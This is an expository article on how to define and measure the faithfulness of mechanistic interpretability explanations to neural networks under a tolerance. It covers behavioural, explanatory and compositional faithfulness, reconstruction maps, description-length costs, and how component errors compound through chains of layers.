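# Behavioural and compositional faithfulness of model explanations under a tolerance

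## Explaining a model, and what it means to match it approximately

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to find out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good, but it doesn't produce a description of how the network works. An explanation is a second procedure for the same task that is simple enough for a person to follow. It can match the network's outputs or the steps that lead to them, and in practice either match holds only approximately.

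### Networks and their parts

A neural network is a chain of functions. The first layer f₁ turns the input x₀ into a new list of numbers x₁ = f₁(x₀), the next layer computes x₂ = f₂(x₁), and so on until the last layer gives the output. The lists in between are the network's activations. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the output is a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Most language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and small sub-networks called MLPs, which process each position separately.

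A component is any part of the model with its own inputs and outputs, such as a layer, an attention head or a single neuron. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) represent a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the routes between them, but the nodes could also be individual neurons. A circuit is a subset of such a graph that researchers propose carries out a particular task.

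A circuit cannot run alone, because its components need input from the parts left out. Ablation replaces each missing signal with zero, an average over many inputs, or the value the signal took on some other input. For example, suppose the task is to complete a sentence about a war that lasted from 1973 to "19..", where a sensible answer is a later year. Shi and colleagues describe running the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, and feeding the circuit the activations from that run. The new sentence has the same form but no longer requires the answer to exceed 73. The choice of replacement matters a good deal. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested a published circuit of 26 attention heads, which scored 0.956 (1 is a full match) with averages but 0.644 with values from another prompt.

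Neurons are often hard to describe because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common remedy is to train a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are called sparse features because only a few are active at a time, and people can often name them. A transcoder applies the same idea to the computation performed by one of the model's layers. It is a sparse layer trained to predict the original layer's output from its input, so that it can replace that layer.

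### Same outputs, different steps

Two sorting programs show why the steps might matter. Insertion sort takes the next number in the list and slides it into place among those it has already handled. Selection sort finds the smallest number it has not yet placed and swaps it into the next position from the front. Both need three passes to sort a list of four numbers.

| | Insertion sort | Selection sort |
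|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 4 2 1 | 3 4 2 1 |
| After pass 1 | 3 4 2 1 | 1 4 2 3 |
| After pass 2 | 2 3 4 1 | 1 2 4 3 |
| After pass 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

Suppose someone explains a machine as running selection sort when it actually runs insertion sort. Both algorithms return the same result for every list, so nobody could find the mistake by looking only at the results. But the explanation is wrong about what the machine does along the way. If the power fails after the second pass, the explanation predicts that the two smallest numbers are already at the front, when the 1 is still at the back.

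In *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity*, Sohail and Ali (2025) call two programs functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input. They rank this as the weakest kind of equivalence they compare, because infinitely many programs share any given table of inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a program searches through pairs of numbers for solutions to an equation and returns the largest, 181, while a functionally equivalent program returns 181 without using the equation.

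Neural networks can differ in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hard-coded transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sort the list and inspect the result, and two use counting to catch duplicates. There were 100 variants of each design, and all 600 networks were right at least 96 per cent of the time, so accuracy does little to distinguish the methods. Comparing activations distinguished them better. On a measure from 0 to 1 of how interchangeable two groups of networks are internally, the sorting designs averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting designs.

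### Behavioural and explanatory faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the two sorts of match separate names. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness when its steps match as well. In their definition, an explanation E is explanatorily faithful to a model M over a data distribution D to the extent that the intermediate activations sᵢ that E gives at each layer i closely match the model's own activations xᵢ on inputs from D. With passes in place of layers, selection sort fails as an account of the machine above at i = 1 and i = 2, and succeeds only at the end. (For feature attributions, which score how much each part of an input mattered to an output, "faithfulness" has several other senses, and Shanklin, Němeček and Biega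 (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that three of them can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.)

This distinction rests on an older one by the vision scientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing machine can be studied at three levels: what it computes and why (computational), which representations and steps it uses (algorithmic), and how it is physically realised (implementation). Insertion sort and selection sort are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, which is where Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness. Anyone with a neural network's weights can fully describe its implementation level by listing every multiplication. For a single input, such a list is even a formal proof of the network's output, but it is far too long and unstructured for anyone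 to learn from.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is a correct account of a network at the algorithmic level. In their view, a network that does well on unseen data must have absorbed some of the regular structure of its training data, so its internal computations already amount to an explanation of its outputs. They call this the ur-explanation and see interpretability as the work of extracting it. Their argument borrows from realists in the philosophy of science, who say that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be a miracle if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They extend the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. If it predicts the activations at every layer and interventions support it, it would be a strange coincidence for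 it to be far from the ur-explanation.

They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique, which looks like the weakest part of their argument. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, each predictive and causally aligned with the network's states. If incompatible explanations can all meet these two criteria, then meeting them does not show that an explanation is unique.

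The opposing view is that an explanation can be faithful only to a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, found a similar premise behind much earlier work. They called it the "Model Assumption", that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They stated it so that others could examine it, and took no position on its merits. There is a respectable case for accepting it. Anyone can check outputs, but "reasoning process" has no agreed definition, and it is unclear how to compare two of them. Comparing layers does not show whether two processes are the same, because one can spread the same computation over many layers or flatten it into few, as Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. Once a circuit and a model agree in all their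 behavioural statistics, calling the circuit the real mechanism seems to add nothing that a test could confirm.

A behaviourist can reply to the apparent counterexample of the sorting machine that cutting the power is also an experiment, and that what the machine then displays is more behaviour. If "behaviour" includes responses to interventions, the two programs no longer behave alike. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reaches a similar position by a different argument. It rejects the idea that there is one true way to divide a network into parts, and would judge each division by the prediction, intervention and causal understanding it supports.

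The remaining dispute is about untested inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the space of inputs is too large for a behavioural account to cover case by case, so it must leave regions out or blur them together, and that it deserves little confidence on unfamiliar inputs. This is a good reason to want an account of the steps, but it doesn't show that a readable one exists, which they themselves treat as a conjecture.

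### Three choices behind a tolerance

In practice, an explanation almost never matches a model exactly under either kind of faithfulness. An explanation is an approximation and leaves things out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that its output will always differ from the model's on some inputs. (There could be exceptions, since a large network could happen to compute a simple function exactly.) They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure instead. Sohail and Ali note that even the same program can give different results on two machines that round numbers differently.

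The usual remedy is to relax the equality M(x) = E(x) to d(M(x), E(x)) ≤ ε, where d is a distance and ε, the tolerance, is the largest mismatch that still counts as a match. This condition can be applied to the whole model or to each part. Gauderis and colleagues call an explanation compositionally faithful when its human-readable account of every component it covers is enough to rebuild that component to within ε. In either case, ε means little until one specifies the distance, the inputs, and how to combine the results over those inputs.

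Whether an explanation approximately matches a model depends on how the distance between their outputs is measured. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 51 per cent and "John" 49, and the explanation reverses the figures. Each probability differs by only two percentage points, but the model and the explanation choose different answers. Relative error can also be large when the model's effect is close to zero. If the model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.03, the gap is only 0.02 but the relative error is 200 per cent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces many of the worst scores on individual prompts to division by a small number, rather than to faults in the circuits.

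How closely an explanation matches a model depends on the inputs used to compare them. Gauderis and colleagues observe that a distance over naturally occurring data tests whether the explanation fits what one observes, while a distance over data from interventions tests whether it gets the causes right. The mix of ordinary inputs matters too. The 26-head circuit that Zhang and colleagues tested is for completing sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". When averages replace what the circuit leaves out, it makes the same choice as the model on more than 97 per cent of the prompts that the model gets right, but on only 15.2 per cent of those it gets wrong. In one of their test sets, the model erred on 225 of 26,000 prompts, so a circuit could disagree with the model on all 225 and still agree with it more than 99 per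 cent of the time.

**The combination.** Three forms of tolerance are common:

- average: the mean of d(M(x), E(x)) over inputs drawn from D is at most ε;
- worst case: d(M(x), E(x)) is at most ε for every input x in a stated set;
- share of inputs: d(M(x), E(x)) exceeds ε on at most a fraction δ of inputs drawn from D.

A worst-case bound over all the inputs in D implies both a bound on the average distance and a bound on the share of inputs that exceed the tolerance. A bound on the average gives a weaker guarantee about the share, by Markov's inequality. If the mean distance is at most ε, then at most a fraction ε/t of the inputs can lie at distance t or more, so a mean of 0.01 allows one input in a hundred to be off by 1. A bound on the share doesn't limit the distance on the remaining inputs, which can be large. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the prompts on which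 known circuits depart furthest from their models. In one of these prompts, Tiffany and Sean go to a house and Sean gives somebody a basketball. The model's top prediction for the next word is "Tiffany", and the circuit's is "them".

Worst-case guarantees are harder to achieve than average-case ones. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) calculates the layer width needed to compute many logic gates at once when k of the layer's m inputs are active. The fraction of wrong gates tends to zero if the width grows faster than k. Getting every gate right requires a width of order k log m for a typical input, and of order k² log m for every possible input. Maxima are also harder to measure than averages. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) discuss the choice between the two for a related property, how much an explanation changes when its input changes. They note that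 random samples are enough to estimate an average, whereas a maximum requires a search and may reflect only a few isolated points.

Before averaging the differences, we also need to remove their signs. In this example, a model and an explanation each give a score on four inputs.

| Input | Model | Explanation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 6.0 | +4.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 1.0 | −4.0 |
| C | 3.0 | 3.1 | +0.1 |
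| D | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 |

Both sets of scores average 4.0, so the mean signed gap is zero, and a researcher who compares only the averages will report a perfect match. However, the mean absolute gap is 2.05, the largest is 4, and half of the inputs fail at a tolerance of ε = 0.5.

A tolerance need not depend on the size of the gaps at all. The equivalence test of Shi and colleagues checks only whether the circuit outscores the model on close to half of the inputs, where ε is the permitted departure from one half. The four gaps above meet that condition exactly, for any ε. Even so, none of the four circuits that Shi and colleagues took from trained transformers passed the test, though the two hard-coded ones did.

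## The two notions defined: matching outputs and rebuilding each component

To apply the condition d(M(x), E(x)) ≤ ε to the parts of a model, one must first decide what the parts are, what each part computes, and what counts as a description of it. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), set out a framework that keeps these decisions separate. They intended it for models that are transparent by design, and Gauderis and colleagues adapted it to trained networks, where descriptions are rarely exact. Both groups use category theory, a branch of mathematics about processes and how they combine, but a drawing, some functions and a list of words are enough to follow the definitions.

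### Boxes, wires and words

Tull and colleagues give the example of a small model that predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. A wire labelled "season" runs into two boxes. One box turns the season into an amount of rain, and the other turns it into a sprinkler setting. A third box combines the rain and sprinkler setting into wetness, and a fourth turns wetness into slipperiness.

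The drawing is the model's syntax and shows only which box feeds which. The semantics specifies what the boxes compute, by giving a set of possible values for each wire and a function for each box. The season wire carries one of four values, the sprinkler wire carries 0 or 1, and the other wires carry numbers. Suppose the rain box returns 80 mm for winter, 60 for spring, 30 for summer and 70 for autumn. Changing these four figures gives a different model with the same syntax. Redrawing the four boxes as a single box from season to slipperiness changes the syntax but not the overall function.

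Let D be a diagram, f one of its boxes and ⟦f⟧ that box's function. The functions of the boxes and the wiring determine the function of the whole diagram, ⟦D⟧. If D is a box f followed by a box g, then ⟦D⟧(x) = ⟦g⟧(⟦f⟧(x)). In a neural network, the boxes are the components, and training fixes their functions.

The remaining ingredient is H, a collection of human-interpretable terms such as "season", "average rainfall" and "total moisture". Tull and colleagues acknowledge that this part is not fully formal, since they do not specify what makes a term human-friendly. They also do not require H to have rules for combining terms, because few models have terms that combine so neatly. A person works out what the whole model does by following the wires to combine the functions that the terms stand for.

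### Labels from structure and labels from behaviour

An interpretation connects the boxes to H by two routes. The structure-based interpretation, σ, gives each box f a term σ(f) directly. The behaviour-based interpretation, β, gives a term to each function according to what it computes. Gauderis and colleagues require the two routes to lead to the same term:

σ(f) = β(⟦f⟧) for every box f that has a term.

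A label based only on where a component sits in the drawing can misdescribe its function. Someone might label the rain box "average rainfall" because it sits between the season wire and the rain wire, when the four numbers inside are average temperatures. A label based only on behaviour can hide differences in structure. For example, a single label for a whole sorting machine covers both insertion sort and selection sort.

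The agreement condition requires two boxes with the same function to have the same term. Tull and colleagues relax this by taking the wires into account. In their example, the number 1 means "on" on the sprinkler wire and 1 mm on the rain wire. Gauderis and colleagues don't include the wires in their condition, so a box that doubles a price and a box that doubles a distance would need the same term if both wires carry plain numbers. This matters little when terms describe computations ("doubles its input"), but it is awkward when they describe roles.

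A description can also agree with a component but be uninformative, as when every component is labelled "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues use this example to justify the stricter condition that a description must contain enough detail to rebuild the component.

### The two relaxed equalities

Rebuilding needs a reconstruction map, ρ, which turns each term back into a function. An interpretation is compositionally faithful to within ε if there is a map ρ such that

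d(⟦f⟧, ρ(σ(f))) ≤ ε for every component f that the interpretation covers.

In other words, one takes the description of a component, builds a function from the description alone, and measures how far this function is from the component. For the rain box, the description might be "75 mm in autumn and winter, 45 mm in spring and summer". The function built from it is off by 5 mm in autumn and winter and by 15 mm in the other two seasons. With the largest error as the distance, the description passes at ε = 15 mm and fails at 10 mm. (Read literally, the symbols in the original definition range over every diagram one can assemble from the boxes, including the entire model. The accompanying text speaks of each component, which is the more useful reading.)

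Compositional faithfulness is close to explanatory faithfulness, which compares the activations that the model and the explanation produce. Compositional faithfulness compares functions instead, so one can test it on values that a component never receives in ordinary use.

The other relaxed equality applies to a redrawn model. A refinement replaces each box of D with a diagram of other boxes, usually simpler ones, which gives a new diagram D′. In the exact definition, which Tull and colleagues also use, the replacement for each box must compute the same function as the box, and the whole diagrams then match automatically. When Gauderis and colleagues introduce a tolerance, they compare only the whole diagrams:

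d(⟦D⟧, ⟦D′⟧) ≤ ε.

The relaxed version is weaker because it allows a mismatch of up to ε and no longer constrains the individual boxes.

Suppose a model doubles its input and then adds 3, while its explanation adds 1.5 and then doubles. Both compute 2x + 3, so the whole-diagram distance is zero. But at x = 0 the model's first step gives 0 and the explanation's gives 1.5. The explanation therefore matches the model's outputs exactly but fails to match its components at any tolerance below 1.5.

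Gauderis and colleagues hold that compositional faithfulness implies behavioural faithfulness, because anyone who can rebuild every component can combine the rebuilt versions to recover the model's behaviour. At ε = 0 this follows immediately, as long as the interpretation covers every component. At a positive tolerance, errors can grow as they pass through later components, so the combined outputs may differ from the model's by more than ε.

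### What a reconstruction map requires

The only input to ρ is the term, so two components with the same term have the same reconstruction. This limits which components can share a term.

Suppose that components f and g both have the term t. At zero tolerance, ⟦f⟧ = ρ(t) = ⟦g⟧, so f and g have the same function. Conversely, by the agreement condition, components with the same function have the same term. So at ε = 0, terms and functions correspond one to one across the components that the interpretation covers.

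At a positive tolerance, f and g may differ, but not by much. The triangle inequality, which holds for ordinary distances, states that going from one point to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Going from f to g by way of the reconstruction gives

d(⟦f⟧, ⟦g⟧) ≤ d(⟦f⟧, ρ(t)) + d(ρ(t), ⟦g⟧) ≤ 2ε.

If each component multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a fixed slope, and distance is the largest gap between two components' outputs on the same input, then the distance between two components is the difference between their slopes. At ε = 0.05, the description "multiply by 1.05" fits slopes 1.0 and 1.1, since each differs from 1.05 by exactly 0.05. It doesn't fit slope 2.0, which is 0.95 away. No single description can fit both 1.0 and 2.0 unless ε is at least 0.5.

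If a researcher gives two attention heads the same description and the heads differ by more than 2ε, the bound implies that the description fails for at least one of them, whatever reconstruction map is used. For example, the label "a mathematical function" fails in this way if any two comparable components are more than 2ε apart.

Components can pass this check for every pair and still have no single reconstruction within ε of them all. Suppose three components each return a fixed point in the plane, and the points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε. Every pair is within the bound, but the best single point is the centre of the triangle, which is about 1.15ε from each corner. This can't happen when the components return single numbers and the distance is the largest gap between their outputs on any input, because the midpoint between the highest and lowest output at each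 input is within ε of every component's output.

### Faithful but unreadable explanations

If every component has its own term, the limit on sharing has no effect. Suppose H contains the full weights of every component. Each component's "description" is then its list of weights, ρ runs the computation they specify, and the distance is zero throughout. A perfect reconstruction therefore always exists, even for a network that nobody understands.

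Compositional faithfulness does not guarantee that an explanation is intelligible, even if long terms are banned. The definition requires only that some reconstruction map ρ exists, so one could number the components and let ρ be a table that lists the function of each. "Component 17" would then be a perfectly faithful description of component 17.

Gauderis and colleagues deal with this by adding a cost, measured in bits. Among the explanations that are faithful to within ε, they prefer the one with the shortest description. The cost has two parts:

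- representation: the bits needed to specify the diagram and the function of each component;
- interpretation: the bits needed to specify how β assigns terms to those functions.

Using a lookup table does not reduce the total, because the functions and their pairing with terms both count towards it. The paper proves that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest encoding of the explanation.

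In their worked example, a linear classifier turns 64 input features into four scores, two for animals and two for colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire. Drawn as a single box with 256 weights, the classifier costs 2,096 bits. A drawing with separate animal and colour outputs, joined by an unnecessary wire, costs 1,824 bits, and removing the wire brings this down to 1,744. (That is not the minimum. Two unconnected boxes with 32 inputs and two outputs each would cost 1,136 bits on the same scale.)

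A smaller tolerance needs a larger vocabulary, and therefore more bits to pick a term from it. Describing any slope between 0 and 2 at ε = 0.05 requires 20 terms, each covering a range of 0.1, and picking one of them takes about 4.3 bits. At ε = 0.005, there are 200 terms, and picking one takes about 7.6 bits.

The idea has a precursor in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), where Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey study sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few features. They look for the autoencoder with the shortest description among those with reconstruction loss below ε. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), replacing sparsity with description length gives a principled way to choose the feature dictionary's size and discourages needless splitting of features. It is still an open question how to ensure that the features are causally relevant to what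 the model does.

Another gap is that the worked example counts only the cost of the representation, because the interpretation cost depends on the reader. A shorter diagram might have components that are harder to name, and Gauderis and colleagues accept a redrawing as an improvement only if the bits it saves outweigh any added difficulty of interpretation. They can guarantee this if the code assigns shorter lengths to models that people find easier to interpret. But that assumes we can already rank models by how easy they are to interpret, which is much of what we would want a cost to measure.

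### How the choice of distance changes the claim

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only at a given precision and under a given metric, and that both choices depend on what the explanation is for. An explanation used to support a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than one used to monitor or steer a model.

Even with the same components, description and ε, changing the metric changes which slopes the description covers. With ε = 0.05, inputs from 0 to 1 and the largest gap as the distance d, "multiply by 1.05" covers slopes from 1.0 to 1.1. If d is instead the average gap over evenly spread inputs, it covers slopes from 0.95 to 1.15. If the inputs run from 0 to 10 and d is again the largest gap, it covers only slopes from 1.045 to 1.055.

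Whether a description of a language model is right can depend on the choice of inputs. Suppose an attention head copies names in the sentences of some task and copies dates in most other text. The description "copies names" is faithful if d covers only the task's sentences, but unfaithful if it covers text in general. A distance over interventions would involve a different test, such as inserting another name into the head's input and checking whether the head copies it instead. In a short summary of their framework for computational creativity researchers, Gauderis and colleagues argue that faithfulness to a creative process must extend beyond the examples the process learned from.

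*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for attribution scores relative to a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the kinds of altered state that the interventions produce. The training condition is needed because interventions can put a model into states that never arose in training, and a mismatch might then reflect only how the model reacts to unfamiliar states.

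An even more demanding choice is to search for the inputs on which a component and its replacement differ most, since the two can differ widely there even if they match closely on ordinary text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) does this for the language model GPT-2, measuring the largest difference in any single coordinate of the activations and averaging the results. At layer 1, a sparse autoencoder stays within a distance of 1 on such inputs, which is about as much as adversarial inputs change the model's own activations. The gap widens in later layers. The lower bound found by attacks rises along with the proven upper bound, so loose guarantees alone don't explain the widening. The gap is also generally larger for transcoders, which have to imitate a layer's computation, than for autoencoders, which only have to reproduce their input.

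Gauderis and colleagues also allow d to be a premetric, a looser notion of distance than a metric. A premetric is never negative and is zero between a function and itself, but it need not satisfy the triangle inequality or be the same in both directions. It can also be zero between two different functions. For example, if d covers only inputs from 0 to 1, then x and a function that equals x up to 1 and stays flat afterwards are at distance zero. With this d, a tolerance of zero requires functions to match only on inputs from 0 to 1.

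The 2ε bound can fail as well. If d is the square of the largest gap, slopes 1.0 and 1.1 are each 0.0025 from 1.05 but 0.01 from each other, which is four times as far, and the bound becomes 4ε. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, gives no bound. Suppose component A assigns the answer "yes" a probability of 50 per cent, component B assigns it 0 per cent, and their shared reconstruction assigns it 10 per cent. The divergence from the reconstruction is about 0.51 for A and 0.11 for B, so both pass at ε = 0.52. But the divergence of A from B is infinite, because A assigns a probability of 50 per cent to an answer to which B assigns 0.

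### Existing methods, from post-hoc to intrinsic

Gauderis and colleagues sort interpretability methods into levels according to how closely the redrawn diagram has to follow the original.

| Level | Example | What must match | What the method cannot capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Post-hoc | saliency maps | nothing, as there is no redrawn diagram | differences between models that compute the same function in different ways |
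| 1. Architectural | attention heads | the diagram stays as it is | units that cross the architecture's boundaries or lie inside one of its parts |
| 2. Piecewise | transcoders | each component, to within ε | regularities that span several components |
| 3. Global | attribution graphs | the whole diagram, to within ε | where in the original model a mechanism is, without further assumptions |
| 4. Intrinsic | weight-sparse transformers | nothing, as the new model stands alone | the workings of an existing model |

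A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affected the output, for instance by highlighting pixels in an image. It involves no claim about components, so compositional faithfulness doesn't apply to it. At level 1, researchers study the model's own attention heads or neurons. This introduces no redrawing error, but the heads and neurons may not be natural units of computation.

Levels 2 and 3 differ in the same way as the two relaxed equalities. Researchers can compare a transcoder directly with the layer it replaces, so if it fits badly, they know where the problem is. But they fit each transcoder separately, so when several layers jointly compute one feature, this method cannot combine that computation in one place.

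An attribution graph shows how sparse features influence one another and the final output. At level 3, the redrawn model only has to match the original as a whole, so it can combine computation that the original spreads over many layers. As a result, a part of the graph need not correspond to any particular part of the original. Researchers need an extra assumption to claim that something happens in, for example, layer 5. Gauderis and colleagues give the example of assuming that the residual stream, the running total that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, is linear.

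At level 4, researchers train a new model to be easier to understand, for example by forcing most of its weights to be zero. They can then describe its components faithfully, but the description applies to the new model, not the original. This level is included only as a limiting case.

Each step from level 1 onwards gives more freedom to find natural units but makes them harder to trace back to the original model, so the levels are not a ranking from worse to better. Passing at level 2 does not guarantee passing at level 3 with the same ε.

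Levels 2 and 3 also compare functions with functions, and neither condition involves H. A transcoder can match its layer closely even if nobody has described any of its features. Getting from the layer to a human-readable account therefore takes two steps, each with its own error. If the transcoder is within ε₁ of the layer, and the descriptions of its features together rebuild the transcoder to within ε₂, then the descriptions rebuild the layer to within ε₁ + ε₂, provided that d satisfies the triangle inequality. A whole-diagram match gives no such bound for any single layer, so even a perfect description of the redrawn model may leave the original's components unexplained.

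### Component-level abstraction

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) makes a similar distinction between wholes and parts. It starts from causal abstraction, which relates a detailed low-level model to a simpler high-level one. An abstraction map, τ, translates low-level values into high-level values, such as a group of activations into the word "even" or "odd". Most definitions of causal abstraction concern interventions. Setting part of the low-level model to a value, running it and translating the result with τ must give the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding intervention on the high-level model.

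Lorenz and Tull add a stronger requirement, which they call component-level abstraction. Each high-level component f must have its own low-level diagram, π(f), such that

τ(⟦π(f)⟧(x)) = ⟦f⟧(τ(x)).

Running the low-level diagram and then translating must give the same result as translating and then running f. A component-level abstraction provably always gives correct answers to the corresponding questions about the whole model.

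The converse fails. In one of their counterexamples, a high-level variable Y has no causes, and a pair of low-level variables represents it. Another low-level variable, X, influences this pair, but the influence disappears when τ maps the pair to a value of Y. Every high-level intervention gives the right answer. But the high-level component that produces Y has no low-level counterpart, because it has no inputs and no low-level diagram without inputs can produce the pair.

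For a deterministic model such as a neural network, Lorenz and Tull give an exact test of whether an abstraction based on interventions extends to components. Each high-level variable is represented by a group of low-level variables. The abstraction passes exactly when every low-level path into a variable's group from another variable's group goes through the groups that represent its direct causes. The condition is stricter when components are random. If two low-level outputs depend on one shared random step, a high-level model with a separate random step for each output would lose the connection between them. Lorenz and Tull do not know how many practical abstractions pass the test.

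In the simplest case, τ changes nothing and each high-level component equals its low-level diagram. Gauderis and colleagues note that their refinements correspond to this strict case. When τ discards information, a high-level component can be an exact abstraction without being compositionally faithful. For example, suppose a low-level component adds two whole numbers and τ keeps only whether a number is even or odd. The high-level rule is "even if the two inputs match, odd if they don't", and it satisfies the equation above exactly. But the same rule also fits a component that adds the two numbers and then adds 1,000. The outputs of these two components always differ by 1,000, so by the 2ε bound they cannot share a description at any tolerance below 500. They can share one at zero tolerance if d depends only on whether outputs are even or odd. An exact abstraction can therefore count as a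 faithful description if the distance ignores everything that τ discards.

All of these abstraction equations are exact, and Lorenz and Tull leave approximate versions to future work. For interventions on whole models, *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) defines an error by comparing the distributions that interventions produce at the two levels, then combines the errors over interventions and over environments (the background conditions in which the model operates). Under this definition, a high-level model is an "approximate" abstraction whenever the error is above zero, however large, so anyone who wants the word to imply a close match must still choose an ε.

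## From parts to whole: how small component errors add up

Gauderis and colleagues claim that rebuilding every component recovers the behaviour of the whole. This is true when the rebuilt components are exact. When each one may be slightly off, the error of the whole depends on how many components there are, how strongly they magnify differences in their inputs, and which inputs the researcher tested them on.

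### Exact parts

Suppose a model is a chain of n components, f₁ to fₙ, and r₁ to rₙ are the versions rebuilt from their descriptions. Given an input x₀, the model computes x₁ = f₁(x₀), then x₂ = f₂(x₁), and so on. The assembled explanation starts from the same input, y₀ = x₀, and computes y₁ = r₁(y₀), then y₂ = r₂(y₁), and so on.

At zero tolerance, r₁ gives the same output as f₁, so y₁ = x₁. Then r₂ receives the same input as f₂, so y₂ = x₂, and repeating the step gives yₙ = xₙ. The rebuilt components only have to match the originals on values that the model produces, because the explanation never produces any others.

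The argument needs a description of every component and a distance d that registers every difference a later component uses, which a premetric need not do. Suppose the model's earlier component adds two numbers, and the explanation's version of it adds an extra 1,000. If d checks only whether a sum is even or odd, the explanation's version counts as a perfect copy. But if the model's next component reports whether the total exceeds 100, the assembled explanation wrongly reports that 2 + 3 exceeds 100.

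### A bound for a chain

Now let each rebuilt component be off by up to ε, and let e(k) be the largest distance between xₖ and yₖ over the inputs considered. Suppose every component has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so that it stretches the distance between two inputs by a factor of L at most. By the triangle inequality,

d(xₖ, yₖ) ≤ d(fₖ(xₖ₋₁), fₖ(yₖ₋₁)) + d(fₖ(yₖ₋₁), rₖ(yₖ₋₁)).

The first term on the right is the old error after passing through the component, which is at most L·e(k−1). The second is the new error from the rebuilt component, which is at most ε. Therefore

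e(k) ≤ ε + L·e(k−1), with e(0) = 0.

Applying this n times gives e(n) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹). At ε = 0.01, the bound grows as follows.

| Components | L = 0.5 | L = 1 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10.23 |

When L is below 1, earlier errors shrink as they pass through later components, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the chain is. At L = 1, the errors add up without shrinking or growing. At L = 2, the bound roughly doubles with each component, and after ten components it is over a thousand times the tolerance.

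The error reaches the bound in a simple model where each component doubles its input and each rebuilt version doubles its input and adds 0.01. After ten steps, the explanation is off by exactly 10.23, so nobody can derive a smaller bound from n, ε and L alone.

The same calculation shows that using a single tolerance for all components is wasteful. With L = 2 and ten components, later steps can multiply an error in the first component by 512, while an error in the last reaches the output unchanged. Keeping the total error within 0.1 requires a shared tolerance ε of about 0.0001. A researcher could accept larger errors in the late components by describing the early ones more precisely.

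Transformers are likely to have an L above 1. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so if the added part has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, the constant for the whole layer can be as high as 1.1. With L = 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.16 after 10 layers and 11.6 after 50. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so the recursion requires a constant that holds over a bounded range of activations.

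### Inputs that nobody tested

The second term in the derivation compares fₖ and rₖ at yₖ₋₁, the output of the previous rebuilt component. Researchers usually compare them at xₖ₋₁, the model's own activation, because they collect activations by running the model. A small error at xₖ₋₁ does not imply a small error at yₖ₋₁, even if the two points are very close.

For example, suppose a model's first and second components each take a number between 0 and 1 and return it unchanged. The rebuilt first component adds 0.01. The rebuilt second component is exact for numbers from 0 to 1 and returns 100 for anything else. Each passes at ε = 0.01 when tested on the model's own activations. But when the two are run together on an input of 1, the first returns 1.01, so the second returns 100 instead of 1.

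There are two ways to close the gap. One is to make the error bound cover the values that the rebuilt components pass to each other, as the derivation above assumes. The other is to go by way of rₖ(xₖ₋₁) instead:

d(xₖ, yₖ) ≤ d(fₖ(xₖ₋₁), rₖ(xₖ₋₁)) + d(rₖ(xₖ₋₁), rₖ(yₖ₋₁)).

Here it is enough to measure the error on the model's own activations, but the Lipschitz constant must be that of the rebuilt component. The component that jumps from 1 to 100 has no finite Lipschitz constant, so it fails this condition. This version also works for root-mean-square errors, since they satisfy the triangle inequality too.

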